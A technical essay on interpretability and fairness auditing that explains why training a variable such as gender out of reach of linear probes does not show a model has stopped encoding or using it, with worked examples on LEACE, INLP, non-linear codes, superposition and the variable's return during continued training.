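# Training a variable out of reach of linear probes: what it shows about whether the model represents it

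## What a linear probe measures and the claims made from it

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input. Probes were first used for analysis. A linguist might use one to test whether a language model's internal activity distinguishes nouns from verbs. Developers now also use probes in training. They train a model to lower the probe's reading, hoping that the model will stop taking account of a person's gender or stop producing harmful text. When the probe can no longer detect the property, they may report that the model no longer represents it, but the result shows only that the probe could not predict the property from the model's internal activity.

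### Activations, probes and scores

Suppose a company uses a language model to score résumés and interviews the applicants with high scores. The software splits each résumé into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The list at one layer and one token position, for one résumé, is called an activation. In large models, an activation contains thousands of numbers, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them.

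Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the activations at layer 20 carry the applicant's gender, simplified here to two values. She collects several thousand résumés from people whose gender she knows, runs the screener on each, and records the activation z at the last token. Then she fits a probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results and a constant: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b. The probe predicts "woman" if the score is high and "man" if it is low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. She tests the probe on résumés that weren't used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

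Accuracy alone can mislead because it depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If 70 of 100 test résumés come from men, a probe that labels every résumé "man" is right 70% of the time without detecting anything, so the chance level for accuracy on that set is 70%. AUROC does not depend on the mix. It is the share of all woman–man pairs in which the woman's résumé has the higher score. If two women score 0.9 and 0.4 and two men score 0.6 and 0.1, the woman scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A useless probe gets 0.5 on average, though with 100 résumés of each gender its AUROC can vary by chance between roughly 0.42 and 0.58. An AUROC far below 0.5 does not show that the information is absent, because flipping the sign of the probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

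For a numerical variable, such as years of experience, the usual measure is R², which is 1 when the probe predicts every value exactly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average each time. A high R² does not show where the signal comes from. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a model that controls a robot arm, and their probe predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95. When they changed the object named in the instruction, such as from a pear to an apple, the probe's output hardly changed. Its predictions were probably based on the camera images and not the instruction, even though progress on a task depends on what the task is.

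In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives the standard reason for restricting a probe to weighted sums. Activations preserve nearly everything in the input, so a powerful enough probe can learn to work out the answer itself. Such a probe, fitted to the screener's activations, might find gender much as a fresh model reading the résumé would. The restriction makes a success more informative about the screener but a failure less informative, since it rules out only one kind of function.

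### Training that lowers the reading

The most direct method is to fit a probe once, freeze it, and add a penalty based on its reading to the training loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ), where θ is the network's weights, R is the ordinary task loss, ω is a non-negative measure of the violation, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For the screener, ω could be the average squared distance of the probe's score from a neutral value. Training then changes the layers below the probe so that the score varies less between men and women. Because the probe is frozen, the activations only have to stop differing along one direction, and a finite λ may not remove even that difference completely.

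Developers can instead refit the probe throughout training, as an adversary. The standard method comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), which sought image features that looked the same whether a picture was synthetic or real. With gender in place of the image source, the objective is E = L_task − λL_probe. The probe's weights are updated to lower the probe's loss, while the layers beneath it are updated to lower the task loss and raise the probe's loss. To do both with ordinary training software, Ganin and Lempitsky put a "gradient reversal layer" between the network and the adversary. It leaves the activation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. They point out that the adversary's loss measures how far the two groups still differ only if the adversary is the best one available. Their adversary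 can be a multi-layer network, whereas a linear adversary penalizes only the differences that linear probes can find.

A third method builds the removal into the network. If v is a direction of length 1 that a probe has found for gender, the developer inserts a step that replaces each activation z with z − (v·z)v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (3, 1), the component along v is 2.6, and subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose component along v is zero. Other directions usually carry information about gender too, so iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeatedly fits a probe and projects out its direction, until a new probe predicts gender no better than chance. LEACE, a related method, adjusts the activations so that the two groups have the same average. If training continues with the removal step in place, the layers before and after it adapt to it.

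A probe can also supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the screener writes a short assessment before it scores, and receives a reward when experienced recruiters agree with it. The developer runs a probe on the activation at each token of the assessment, turns each probe score into a penalty, and subtracts the total from the reward. Fel and colleagues separate two effects. Training makes low-penalty assessments more probable, which changes what the model writes. If the developer also lets gradients flow through the probe's score, training changes the activations that go with the same text. The probe can read activations from the model in training, from a frozen copy of its starting version, or from a different model. In the last two cases, no gradient from the probe's score directly changes the activations of the model in training.

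### Five claims

After any of these procedures, "the model no longer represents gender" may stand for any of the following:

- (a) This particular probe fails at this layer.
- (b) No linear probe predicts gender from this layer better than chance.
- (c) The layer does not encode gender: no function of its activations, however complicated, predicts gender better than chance.
- (d) The model does not use gender: changing the applicant's gender and nothing else would leave the output as it was.
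- (e) The model nowhere encodes or computes gender, at any layer or token position.

Claim (c) entails (b), because if no function recovers gender from the layer, no linear function does. Claim (b) entails (a), because the auditor's own probe is a linear function. Claim (e) entails all the others, including (d), because a model whose score changed with gender alone would have to pick up gender somewhere. None of these entailments holds in reverse.

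The step from (a) to (b) fails most often in practice. A linear probe reads a single direction, and training against a fixed probe only targets that direction, so the training nearly guarantees that this probe will no longer detect the variable. Fel and colleagues trained vision and language models and found that refitted linear probes recovered the variable in most settings.

The same work provides a nearly clean counterexample to the step from (b) to (c). Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image network, to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures that always showed landbirds against land and waterbirds against water. The unwanted variable was the background. With LEACE inserted at layer 9, the original probe direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe with 0.59. A non-linear probe on the same activations scored above 0.98, because the background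 had moved from the activations' averages to how they varied together. The 0.59 is a little above chance, so (b) held only approximately, but (c) was clearly false. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

Neither of claims (c) and (d) implies the other. A variable can be present in the activations without affecting the output. In another part of the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised only the output's response to the background. The original probe still read the background at the same layer with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network did worst was 51.6% after ordinary training and between 85.9% and 93.8% with the penalty, depending on its form. The network still encoded the background but had largely stopped relying on it, though the remaining errors may reflect some reliance.

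The robot experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted activations along their probe's direction so that its progress reading jumped forward by a fifth of the task. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the arm's actions did not become those of a later stage. This shows that shifting activations along that direction did not control the arm's behaviour. The policy could still use progress, because the direction that best predicts a variable can differ from the one along which the activations change with it, as Fel and colleagues stress.

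Conversely, a model can use a variable that is not encoded in the activation being tested. The auditor's probe is applied at the last token, but later layers of a language model can draw information from other positions, such as the applicant's name at the top of the page. Gender can then affect the score without passing through the activation she tested.

A variable can affect the output through the tested layer even when it can't be recovered from that layer. For example, a screening model might favour senior men and junior women, in a pool where half of each gender is senior. The last layer before the score needs to hold only whether the applicant belongs to a favoured combination. Half the men and half the women do, so gender can't be recovered from that fact alone, yet changing the gender on any résumé reverses the decision. Earlier layers must have held both gender and seniority to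 compute it, so claim (e) is false of such a model even though (c) is true of its last layer.

| | Some linear probe reads gender at this layer | No linear probe reads gender at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes gender | Possible. The model may use gender or may not. | Possible, as a non-linear code. The model may use gender, since later layers can decode it. |
| The layer does not encode gender | Impossible: a working probe is proof of encoding. | Possible. The model may still use gender, by a route around the layer or mixed with another variable as in the seniority example. |

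The screener could therefore be using the variable in any cell that can occur. A linear probe reading of zero places the screener in the right-hand column but does not determine the row.

Claim (d) concerns the effect of changing gender *alone*, which is different from equal results for men and women. A screener that marks down career breaks may score women lower on average but return the same score when only the name and pronouns change. Whether that counts as not using gender depends on whether the auditor treats the career break as part of gender or as part of the rest of the résumé, and she has to decide this before testing.

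Claim (e), read literally, is false for anything the text discloses. The screener's first layer encodes the tokens themselves, so if one of them is "Maria" or "she", a lookup table can recover gender from the activations at that position. No penalty at layer 20 changes this. People who assert (e) presumably mean that the model does not use the disclosure, in that no later layer combines the scattered cues into a judgement about the applicant. That is a claim about what the model computes, which a probe at one layer is poorly suited to test.

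Fel and colleagues' five levels of monitors match this list fairly well. The first reuses the original probe, the second refits a linear probe, and the third refits a non-linear one at the same layer. Failures at these levels bear on (a), (b) and (c) respectively. The fourth moves to other layers and bears on (e). The fifth gives the input or output to a separate model. Its success shows that gender can be inferred from the text, but is no evidence about the screener's internals. No level tests (d), and Fel and colleagues measure behaviour separately.

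### Two senses of "represent"

Part of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "represent". Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation "a representation", or, in a slightly richer sense, say that an activation represents whatever it carries information about. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something stronger. Harding describes their notion as tied to explanation, so that saying a system represents a property supports claims such as "had it not represented this, it would have failed at the task". Denying that layer 20 represents gender in the information sense means asserting (c). But a layer can carry a lot of information about gender without representing it in the explanatory sense, if nothing later depends on that information.

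Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, but accepts that practitioners can treat them roughly as such. If they are treated that way, showing that a pattern does not represent a property requires showing only that one criterion fails, though even that is hard.

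A probe's loss can give a lower bound on the information that activations carry about a variable, but not an upper bound. Harding's test for information is whether someone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on unseen examples falls below a threshold. The information that the activations h carry about gender Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the initial uncertainty minus what remains once h is known. The test works because a probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. With equal numbers of men and women, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. A probe with a loss of 1 bit proves only that they carry at least zero, which is always true. Showing that the activations carry no information about gender therefore requires an argument about all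 possible probes.

According to Harding, an auditor who claims that the model does not use gender should test the claim by intervening on the activation. The auditor should reduce the information about gender that the later layers can decode, keep other properties as they were, and see whether the output gets worse in a way that the loss of gender information would explain. Because nobody can observe directly how the later layers decode gender, Harding uses a family of plausible probes as a stand-in. If that family contains only linear probes, removing the linearly decodable information is enough, and an unchanged output is evidence against use. Harding treats the restriction to linear probes as defeasible and criticises INLP on this point, because later layers that decode non-linearly can still use information that remains after a projection defeats every linear probe. The restriction fails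 in the bird network, where linear readability returned within two layers.

In practice, requiring that a representation can be wrong adds little to the case for denying that a model represents gender. Harding wants to be able to say that a screener treated a man named Andrea as a woman and scored him accordingly, and that correcting the activation would have improved the score. If nothing downstream responds to the trace of gender, no activation can misrepresent gender in this sense, so this criterion fails whenever the use criterion does.

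Harding's criteria are also relative to a task. The screener might not represent gender when scoring but still represent it when drafting a rejection letter that begins "Dear Ms". *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task loses too much generality. It also rejects the error condition, because a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success in a particular domain. Without the tie to a task, it would be harder to show that a model does not represent gender, since evidence about scoring alone would not be enough. The task-relative version seems more useful to an auditor examining one product, provided she names the task.

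Neuroscientists have had the same argument over brain scans, where they fit linear classifiers to patterns of activity and commonly infer that a region represents what a classifier can decode from it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because a classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study they cite, classifiers decoded visual information with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is the region specialised for motion. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a related point with a simulation that recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, which worked because one form maps systematically onto the other.

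Ritchie and colleagues also reject the inference from failed decoding to absent representation. In the anterior patches of the macaque face-processing system, classifiers working on brain scans could not decode which face the animal was seeing, but recordings from single neurons show that those patches represent identity strongly. The analogy with networks is imperfect, because a scan blurs many neurons together, while an auditor can record every number in an activation exactly. Exact recording removes that cause of false negatives, but a linear classifier may still not easily read the code in use, which is another cause that Ritchie and colleagues name.

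They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Showing that a system lacks one therefore means showing that the information is absent or that it plays no such role, and a classifier's failure shows neither. They ask for evidence that links the structure of the activity to behaviour. In one line of work, for example, the distance of a brain pattern from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people responded. They treat even this result as suggestive, not conclusive. By the same standard, the screener needs evidence about how its scores vary with gender, in addition to the probe results.

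Some neuroscientists quoted by Ritchie and colleagues use a narrower definition, calling a property *explicitly* represented when a weighted sum of neural activities can read it out. Under that definition, establishing (b) is enough to show that the layer does not explicitly represent gender, but it does not settle whether the screener's scores depend on gender.

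## Why a variable can be fully encoded while a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so its average depends only on the average activation. If the screener's average activation is the same for women and men, every linear probe gives the two groups the same average score. The groups can still differ in how their activations are spread around that average, and a non-linear function can use this difference to recover gender, sometimes without error.

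### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that linear probes fail, as measured by their loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every class. Failure means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, a condition the paper calls linear guardedness. In a pool that is 30% women, for example, the best constant guess under cross-entropy is a 30% probability of "woman" for everyone. The condition covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two losses.

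To see why equal averages are sufficient, suppose that women and men have the same mean activation m. Any linear probe then gives both groups the same average score, w·m + b. If the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score (Jensen's inequality). The probe therefore does no better than giving every applicant the score w·m + b, which is itself no better than the best constant guess.

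Equal means are necessary because a linear probe can do better than a constant guess whenever the means differ. Suppose the women's mean is m₁, the men's mean is m₀ and the share of women is p. A logistic probe converts its weighted sum into a probability. With its weights at zero and a suitable constant, it outputs p for everyone, and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). If the means differ, this gradient is not zero, so moving the weights slightly towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove the general version, for any number of classes.

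The quantity p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) is also the covariance between the activation and gender, with gender coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. An equivalent condition is therefore that every number in the activation has zero covariance with gender. For a numerical variable such as years of experience, zero covariance means a linear regression predicts no better, in squared error, than always guessing the average.

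The two groups can still differ in every other way, including their variances, the covariances between pairs of numbers in the activation, and more complicated properties of their distributions. LEACE leaves most of these differences because it applies the same linear map and the same shift to every activation, and for a two-valued variable it removes only one dimension. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, with 18 categories, from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in the same test, and a linear probe still scored above the majority-class rate afterwards. Because LEACE removes less, it does much less damage to the rest of the activation, but it also leaves more information from which a non-linear function might recover the variable.

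### A code in two numbers

The earlier screening model favours senior men and junior women. Its last layer held only whether an applicant was in one of these groups, which is not enough to recover gender. If the layer also held the applicant's seniority, gender would be fully recoverable, but a linear probe still could not detect it.

Let z be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let c be +1 for senior and −1 for junior applicants. Half of each gender is senior, so z and c are independent. The layer holds two numbers, h₁ = c and h₂ = zc. The favoured applicants are those with zc = −1.

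| Applicant | z | c | Activation (c, zc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior woman | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| Junior woman | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Senior man | −1 | +1 | (1, −1) |
| Junior man | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The mean is (0, 0) for both women and men, and each number has a variance of 1 in both groups. The groups differ only in the covariance of the two numbers, which is +1 among women, where the numbers always agree, and −1 among men, where they always disagree.

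A probe with weights 2 and 1 gives the women scores of 3 and −3 and the men scores of 1 and −1. The woman scores higher in two of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Other weights give the same result, because each group's scores are symmetric around the probe's constant term. For every pair in which the woman scores higher, there is another in which the man scores higher by the same amount.

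Multiplying the two numbers recovers gender exactly, because h₁h₂ = c·zc = zc² = z. A neural network can also recover it without multiplication, using two neurons with the common ReLU activation function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise: z = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) − 1. For a woman, h₁ + h₂ is 2 or −2, so one neuron outputs 2 and the result is +1. For a man, the sum is 0 and the result is −1. The layer after the one the auditor probed can therefore encode gender linearly again.

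### Chance on one measure and 75% on another

Although the AUROC is 0.5, a linear rule can classify three of the four applicants correctly, an accuracy of 75% against a chance level of 50%. The rule "woman if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" correctly classifies the senior woman and both men and misclassifies only the junior woman.

Fitting a probe in the usual way will not reliably find this rule. A logistic probe fitted to a large sample of these applicants has weights close to zero, and their signs depend on chance variation in the sample. Its accuracy on new applicants can be 25%, 50% or 75%, while its AUROC remains 0.5. An auditor who reports accuracy may therefore get a different result from each sample.

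Decisions based on a layer that is linearly guarded against gender can still differ by gender. If the company interviewed everyone for whom h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, it would interview half of the women and none of the men. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity among the conditions equivalent to linear guardedness, but they define parity as equal *average* scores. The average of h₁ + h₂ is 0 for both women and men, and the difference appears only when the company applies a cut-off.

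For this reason, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) distinguishes two versions of guardedness. In the loss-based version, access to the activations lowers the best logistic probe's cross-entropy by less than some small ε. In the accuracy-based version, the best logistic probe's accuracy exceeds the majority-class rate by less than ε. The paper proves that if the accuracy-based version holds and there are equal numbers of women and men, then for any linear yes/no decision, the gap between the groups in "yes" rates plus the gap in "no" rates is at most 4ε. In the four-applicant example, the best accuracy is 25 percentage points above chance, so the bound is 1. The interview rule reaches this bound because each gap is 0.5.

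Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that a predictor can be right every time and still have a loss close to that of a coin flip, if it gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. An ordinary logistic probe would lower its loss by scaling up its weights, but a heavy penalty on large weights prevents this, so the loss of a penalized probe can make a readable variable look absent.

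Linear guardedness also doesn't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for men, while for women it is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the other 1%. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess on any convex loss. Yet the woman has the higher value in 99% of woman–man pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. The example is extreme, but it shows that an AUROC above 0.5 after LEACE doesn't prove that the erasure went wrong. An auditor who reports zero linear decodability therefore needs to say which measure the claim refers to.

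A linear layer followed by a choice among more than two options can recover still more. Suppose the layer after the two-number code computes a score for each of four options, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the model picks the option with the highest score. That option identifies which of the four kinds of applicant the code represents, and so reveals gender exactly. Each score is a weighted sum, but picking the highest is non-linear.

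Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a later linear layer could recover gender after linear erasure, using BERT's activations for short biographies. They first removed gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary, until linear classifiers scored no more than 2% above the majority rate. They then trained classifiers with several output classes so that the chosen class would predict gender as well as possible. With four to eight classes, it predicted gender almost perfectly. When they trained ordinary yes/no classifiers to tell two professions apart, the predictions revealed much less about gender. A later linear layer could therefore recover gender after linear erasure, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a layer trained for another purpose would recover it completely.

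Ordinary classifiers can still depend somewhat on gender after linear erasure, however. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations for the same kind of biographies, after which logistic regression could no longer detect gender. They measured how much the rate of correct profession predictions differed between women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations. A gap can remain because LEACE makes the average activations equal for women and men overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

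### Non-linear codes in trained networks

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a puzzle about a small network that stores one variable in this way. The network converts a sentence into numbers with a fixed encoder, then predicts eight yes/no features, such as whether the sentence mentions a food or a country. One solver fitted linear probes to a layer of 64 numbers, using ten random seeds. The probes' accuracy was about 0.97 to 1.00 on seven of the features, but only about 0.445 on country, slightly worse than guessing. The network's own accuracy on country was about 0.964, so the information had to be in that layer.

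The layer stores whether a sentence mentions a country as distance from a centre. In one plane within the 64 dimensions, sentences that mention a country lie near the centre, and the others lie further out on different sides. A non-linear probe given only this plane reached 97.3% accuracy. A second solver assigned each sentence to the group with the nearer average activation and was right 49.5% of the time, as expected if the two averages were nearly equal.

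The network uses this distance to make its country prediction. When the first solver moved sentences without a country towards the centre and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged, the country prediction flipped 82.1% of the time. Moving sentences with a country outwards flipped it 99.2% of the time. The other seven predictions changed in only about 1% of cases. The next layer turns the distance back into a linear signal. Some of its neurons each respond to points on the outer side of a line across the plane. The lines face different directions, so the sum of these neurons' outputs approximates the distance from the centre. The pair of ReLU neurons in the four-applicant example works the same way.

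A linear probe's result also depends on where within a layer the auditor applies it. Just before this layer's ReLU, a linear probe could still decode country well, mostly from 53 neurons whose values were negative for almost every sentence. The ReLU set those negative values to zero, which removed the linear copy of country and left the distance code.

The solver suspected that the puzzle's designers had trained the network to hide country from linear probes at that layer. If so, the puzzle shows that a working network can rely on such a code, but not how often networks develop one without being trained to.

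Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a non-linear code that arose from ordinary training. They trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and carry an activation from each step to the next. The networks stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude instead of along a different direction. Researchers call these "onion" codes because a decoder has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

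In a simplified version, a single number h = t₁ + 0.1t₂ + 0.01t₃ encodes three tokens, each +1 or −1. All three can be recovered exactly from h. If h is 0.91, its sign gives t₁ = +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so t₂ = −1, and adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so t₃ = +1. But a linear probe can only use h itself, which has an AUROC of 1 for the first token, 0.75 for the second and 0.625 for the third, approaching 0.5 for later tokens in a longer sequence. The class averages for the third token differ by only 0.02, while the first token makes h vary by about 2, so a little noise or a modest sample would hide the difference.

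Csordás and colleagues report that their smallest networks learned only the onion code, whereas larger ones had linear representations. This suggests that networks use such codes when they have too few dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. The finding does rule out the claim that networks always store variables as directions.

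### More variables than dimensions

A linear probe can fail because the network has too few dimensions, even when each variable has its own direction. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* notes that networks trained on data with more features than neurons store the features along directions that are not at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The value read along one variable's direction then also changes when other variables change.

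Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores five yes/no variables. Their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, and the activation is the sum of the directions of whichever variables are on. At most two are on at a time, which allows sixteen combinations. Each combination gives a different activation, so a lookup table could recover all five variables without error.

A linear probe can't always tell whether variable 1 is on. The reading along that variable's direction is 1 when only variable 1 is on, but it falls to 0.19 when variable 3 is on as well. The reading is 0.62 when variable 1 is off and its two neighbours are on, so no cut-off separates on from off. Choosing another direction doesn't help, because the midpoint between two of the "on" activations lies on the line between two of the "off" ones. If the sixteen combinations are equally common, the reading along variable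 1's own direction has an AUROC of about 0.89, so superposition in this example makes the linear reading unreliable but still better than chance.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a variable can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Under superposition, recovering the variables requires a non-linear procedure that exploits how few of them are on at once. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding variables in activations, do this by applying the same encoder to every activation. The researchers found that the resulting errors persisted however many training samples they used, and that the autoencoders failed on new combinations of familiar variables. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches separately for the best explanation of each activation, recovered the variables almost equally well on familiar and new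 combinations. For the auditor, a weak probe reading might therefore reflect crowding by other variables, and a probe that works on her test résumés may still fail on unusual ones.

### Language models often make XORs linearly readable

The XOR of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If the features are coded as +1 and −1, their XOR equals their product, up to a change of sign, so the second number in the four-applicant example is an XOR of gender and seniority. A network might compute such a combination only when its task requires it. If so, linear probes would usually miss anything that a language model stored as a product.

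Linear probes can sometimes read the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is. An experimenter who expected otherwise tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, using statements about which country a city is in. Half of the statements contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on a middle layer predicted the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for that combination. Several variations gave similar results.

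The reason is still unclear. One possibility is that wide layers make almost everything linearly readable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read any reasonably smooth variable from a sufficiently rich set of random non-linear features. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with only about 100 features. But width alone doesn't seem to explain the XOR result. When the experimenter shuffled LLaMA's weights, which destroyed what it had learned but kept its size, probes could still read the two simple features but no longer did better than 75% on their XOR. A probe gets 75% without any XOR signal by predicting "true" whenever either feature is true, which is right in three of the four combinations. So something about training made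 the XOR readable. The experimenter tentatively suggested that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and that a probe can combine them.

On this evidence, a linear probe should miss fewer variables in an ordinary language model than the constructed examples suggest, since even combinations with no apparent use often have a linear trace. The same doesn't apply to a model from which someone has deliberately removed a variable's linear trace. The experimenter also split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. This made the two averages equal, so no linear probe could tell the groups apart, but the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" remained linearly readable. The speaker's name should also remain readable, since names and negations were independent.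 Multiplying the two readings then reveals whether a statement contains "not", just as multiplying c and zc recovers an applicant's gender.

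## What training does to a variable when its linear trace is removed

The LLaMA experimenter edited the activations of a network that had finished training. But a developer who removes gender from the screener usually keeps training it, and that training can bring gender back. Fel and colleagues worked out how this happens in networks small enough to analyse mathematically, then looked for the same effects in an image network. At the layer where the variable was removed, it may return along a new direction, persist in a non-linear code, or disappear, and the auditor's fixed probe can fail in all three cases.

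### Why a useful variable comes back

Suppose the screener learns to predict recruiters' ratings, and the recruiters rate women higher than equally experienced men. Let s be an applicant's experience, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let g be +1 for women and −1 for men. Experience and gender are independent, and each rating equals s + 0.5g. One layer of the screener holds two numbers, z₁ = s and z₂ = g. The next layer computes the score z₁ + 0.5z₂, which matches every rating.

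The developer now projects out the second number. The next layer receives (s, 0), and the score becomes s, which is 0.5 too low for every woman and 0.5 too high for every man. The error δ, meaning the score minus the rating, is −0.5g. Gender now predicts the error, so restoring gender would reduce it. Fel and colleagues show that if training continues with the projection in place, the weights that carry gender into the layer change at the rate

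Ẇ_g = −(Pw) · E(δg)

W_g lists the weights from gender to each number in the layer, and w lists the next layer's weights on those numbers. P is the projection, so Pw is the part of w that still affects the score. E(δg) is the average, over all applicants, of the error times gender. In the example, Pw is (1, 0) and E(δg) is −0.5, so the rate of change of W_g is (0.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the first number from s to s + 0.05g.

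The first number, which used to encode only experience, now also encodes gender. Under the formula, the gender component can grow only along Pw, the direction that the next layer already uses, because a copy of gender in any other direction would not change the score. Training continues until the first number is proportional to s + 0.5g and the score matches the ratings again. A fixed probe on the second number outputs 0 for everyone, but a refitted probe can use the first number. If experience is normally distributed, the refitted probe's AUROC is about 0.76.

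Removing gender's linear trace more exactly would not delay its return, since neither factor in the formula depends on how much gender is left in the layer. Before the removal, E(δg) is zero because gender does not predict the trained screener's errors. The removal immediately makes it as large as gender's contribution to the score. Pw is already large because the next layer has to read experience. In a two-layer linear network that Fel and colleagues simulated, the correlation between the variable and one of the output layer's inputs rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

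If the recruiters' ratings did not depend on gender, E(δg) would stay at zero and this pressure would not exist. The argument therefore applies only to variables that help with the training task. It applies when a developer removes gender because past ratings were biased, since gender helps predict those ratings.

The projection also leaves the old encoding intact. The second number no longer affects the score, so training does not change it, and it still equals g just before the projection. An auditor can therefore get opposite results from the same layer, depending on whether she records activations before or after the projection. Fel and colleagues inserted LEACE at the last layer of DINOv2, the image network from the bird experiment, and refitted it at every training step. Linear probes applied just before LEACE still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.96.

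Large language models are residual networks, in which each block reads a running list of numbers and adds its output to that list. Because of this addition, the gradient reaches every earlier block directly, and each block below the projection receives the same signal to restore the variable. The change that restores it may therefore occur in layers far below the one the auditor tests. Blocks above the projection can also write the variable back along the direction the developer removed, and attention can bring it in from other token positions.

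The output's dependence on the variable can return more slowly when other features correlate with it. If experience and gender were strongly correlated, training would first put more weight on experience as a substitute and later shift it back to gender. Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version with a correlation of 0.95. When the substitute's weight peaked, 2% of the extra loss remained, but the output's dependence on the variable had returned to only 53% of its original strength. With uncorrelated features, it would have returned to 86% at the same loss. Longer training restored it completely in both cases. A screener that relies less on gender after a short fine-tuning run may therefore rely on it fully at a later checkpoint.

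### Removing the variable repeatedly

A developer who finds that a refitted probe can read gender again will probably remove the new direction too, which can do more damage than the original removal. In the example, the new direction carries both gender and experience, so projecting it out leaves the next layer with neither. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several earlier studies suggesting that linear removal methods commonly remove information the task needs.

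Fel and colleagues tested repeated removal in a small residual network. The network predicts a yes/no label from six core features and one unwanted variable, all independent, and the label depends on all seven. It has one block of ReLU neurons before the removal point and another after it, followed by a linear output. After ordinary training, they projected out the direction along which the activation covaries with the unwanted variable. They then trained for 6,000 more steps, recomputing the direction every K steps.

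The result depends on which direction is removed. In a related set of runs, the direction removed was instead that of a fitted linear probe. A new linear probe could still read the variable perfectly (R² = 1.00), and the network's accuracy did not change. Because this removal left the variable in place, training had nothing to restore.

The researchers measured accuracy just after a new removal to find out whether the network still relied on the variable. The best possible accuracy on this task was 0.806 with the variable and 0.652 without it. A network whose accuracy stays well above 0.652 after a removal must still be getting the variable in a form the removal misses.

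With 20 or more steps between removals, a linear probe could read the variable again, with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. A new removal then cut accuracy to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell below 0.652 because the removal also took out some of the core features. With 10 or fewer steps between removals, the linear R² never exceeded 0.014, but a probe with a hidden layer of neurons (an MLP probe) reached an R² of 0.99, and accuracy just after a new removal was 0.80. Someone using only linear probes would conclude that this network was free of the variable, although it was using the variable almost as well as any model could.

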